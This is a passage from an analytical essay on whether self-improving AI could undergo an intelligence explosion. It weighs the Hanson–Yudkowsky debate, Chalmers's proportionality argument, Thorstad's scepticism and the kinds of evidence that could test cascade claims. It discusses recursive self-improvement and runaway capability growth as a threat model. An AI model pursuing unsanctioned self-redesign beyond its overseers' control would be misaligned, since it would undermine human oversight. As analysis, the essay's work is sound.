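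The most serious objection is that a pattern can hold in thousands of cases and then fail when its underlying cause changes. Yudkowsky cites the economist Robert Lucas, who made this point in 1976 about inflation and unemployment. Low unemployment had gone with high inflation while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted higher inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the old relationship shifted. Economists who study growth have only observed economies run by human brains, so that cause is the same in all their tests.

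People also disagree about which past cases are relevant. Hanson compares advanced AI with the arrival of farming and industry. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from Moore's law. Yudkowsky mentions an online commenter who grouped advanced AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have so far always been wrong. Each comparison gives a definite answer, but we need some other reason to choose among them.

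Hanson also has few cases, because his growth modes supply only three or four transitions. He estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would not continue. Yudkowsky asked him how anyone could have predicted human intelligence from abstractions tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict it reasonably well.

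#### Yudkowsky's case for causes

Yudkowsky thinks the right way to make a prediction depends on the problem. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understood each part precisely. But people predict when they'll finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine each trip to the shops. In experiments, people who pictured their plans in more detail became more optimistic and less accurate.

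When something is really new, there are no similar cases and its parts are too poorly understood for exact calculation, so he thinks the best we can do is reason about causes and draw rough conclusions where the argument is very one-sided. For example, human engineers produced Moore's law. If they thought a million times faster, they would do a year of thinking in about half a minute, and he would be amazed if their next chip still took 18 months.

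That example is persuasive about the direction of change, but the dispute about cascades is mostly about size. Better designers would speed up progress whether k were 0.6 or 1.2, though the chain would grow only at 1.2. Without measurements or similar cases, we have no good way to notice when a plausible causal account gets the size wrong.

Yudkowsky makes a related criticism of economists. Some of their models assume that people get new ideas by combining old ones, say three at a time. With 100 ideas there are 161,700 such combinations, and with 200 there are about 1.3 million. But the models depend only on the conclusion that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Any other theory with that conclusion would fit the data equally well, so the fit does not show that ideas combine in threes.

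The same objection applies to his use of human evolution. The human leap is consistent with improvements to a mind continuing to get easier, but also with their getting easier up to our level and harder above it. He concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that there is "a great deal of room for things to go wrong".

#### How their predictions turned out

Both men made predictions in 2008 that we can now partly check. Yudkowsky considered a scenario in which programmers steadily improve an AI to average human ability while it remains unable to improve itself. He thought this unlikely and said that it would count somewhat against his view if it happened. The development of language models has looked a lot like this scenario.

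Hanson guessed that the first machines with human-level intelligence would be emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains. Nobody has made one, while language models already do many kinds of skilled work. Yudkowsky also understood Hanson to expect many specialised AIs, none as broadly able as a person, though he warned that he might be misrepresenting him. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could not do biology research the way people do without also being able to learn many other jobs. Today's general-purpose models fit that reply better than the view he attributed to Hanson.

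So extending trends misled Hanson about which technology would come first, and reasoning about causes misled Yudkowsky about how smoothly it would develop. This is a reason to distrust confident forecasts made by either method alone.

### Are proportional gains enough?

Chalmers's 2010 argument does not depend on any particular historical episode. If his proportionality thesis holds, an explosion can follow even if growth never becomes easier. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than they are, and each machine builds another 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. The fiftieth machine would be about 117 times as intelligent as the people who built the first, if intelligence can be meaningfully expressed as a ratio.

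Small departures from this rule eventually make an enormous difference. Suppose each percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before, so that the gains are 10 per cent, 9 per cent, 8.1 per cent and so on. The machines then never exceed about 2.65 times human intelligence. Yet after three generations they have reached 1.30 times the human level, compared with 1.33 times if the gains had stayed at 10 per cent. No existing test of general intelligence could reliably detect a difference that small.

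Chalmers accepted that doubting this proportionality was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. He was later mildly disappointed that none of the replies in a journal's special issue focused on it.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that the growth assumptions behind this claim lack support. An online *Summary* lists five of his reasons for doubt. One is that a long period of exponential or even faster growth is an extraordinary claim, so we should give it very little credence until somebody provides many excellent reasons for it. Another is that good ideas become harder to find.

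He also questions whether better hardware brings proportional gains in intelligence. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Proportional gains would have made computers 33 million times as intelligent. But researchers have found that exponentially better hardware brings linear gains in protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, as it does in chess and Go.

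This is good evidence that more chips alone would not produce an explosion. It is weaker evidence against Chalmers's argument, which is about what a more intelligent designer can do. The comparison also depends on the scale used, since a 33-million-fold increase is only about 25 doublings.

Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is hardest to meet for predictions of growth through several orders of magnitude. A cascade of two or three levels would need much less evidence. The machines that stop at 2.65 times human intelligence would fall far short of the hypothesis he attacks, but they could still change the world. His low starting credence is reasonable, and it works like the sceptic's prior in the trial count. But a lack of evidence for sustained growth is not evidence that growth would stop soon after passing human level.

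### What would count as another case?

We learn most from a new observation if it does not share its causes with the cases we already have, and if we would have learned of it however it turned out. Another *Homo erectus* skull would add detail about the human lineage but would not give us a second lineage. A technological species that evolved on another planet would be a second case, and so would a species there that stayed at the level of apes for a billion years, but nobody has found either.

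AI systems are easier to find, but many are closely related because companies train them by similar methods on much of the same text. If the outcomes of any two systems have a correlation of 0.5, ten systems provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. A hundred provide as much as 1.98, and the total stays below two however many are added. Systems with different designs, from teams that do not copy one another, would therefore add far more information than another dozen versions of the same model.

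Researchers could also decide in advance what to count. They might define a step as a certain gain on a set of tests, specify what would qualify as a cascade, and publish every attempt, including those that led nowhere. If ten of 100 independent steps started cascades, p would probably lie between 6 and 16 per cent, compared with 3 to 36 per cent if one of ten did. Evolution provides only one case, but engineers can make the same small change to many separately trained systems and check whether the next improvement then takes less work.

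Yudkowsky suggested that if many different kinds of AI system could improve themselves for a while but all got stuck at the same point, somewhere below the intelligence of a mouse, this would point to a hidden hard step that evolution might have needed great luck to get past. He warned that once an AI got past it, the rest might be easy. He had little confidence in the idea. The rapid progress of language models gives no sign of such a barrier, though they might still lack some ability that every mouse has.

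The most useful observations would come from just above human level. In 2008 Yudkowsky named two outcomes that his analysis ruled out. In one, an AI improves itself from a low level until it equals a very clever person, and then stops. In the other, programmers push an AI past the cleverest people to a mildly superhuman level, and it goes on improving smoothly without learning to redesign itself. Either outcome would be strong evidence against his analysis. Evolution has left us no evidence about this range. We would have the first case of a cascade there if people improved an AI slowly for years and it then made a series of different discoveries about its own design, each with less work than the last.
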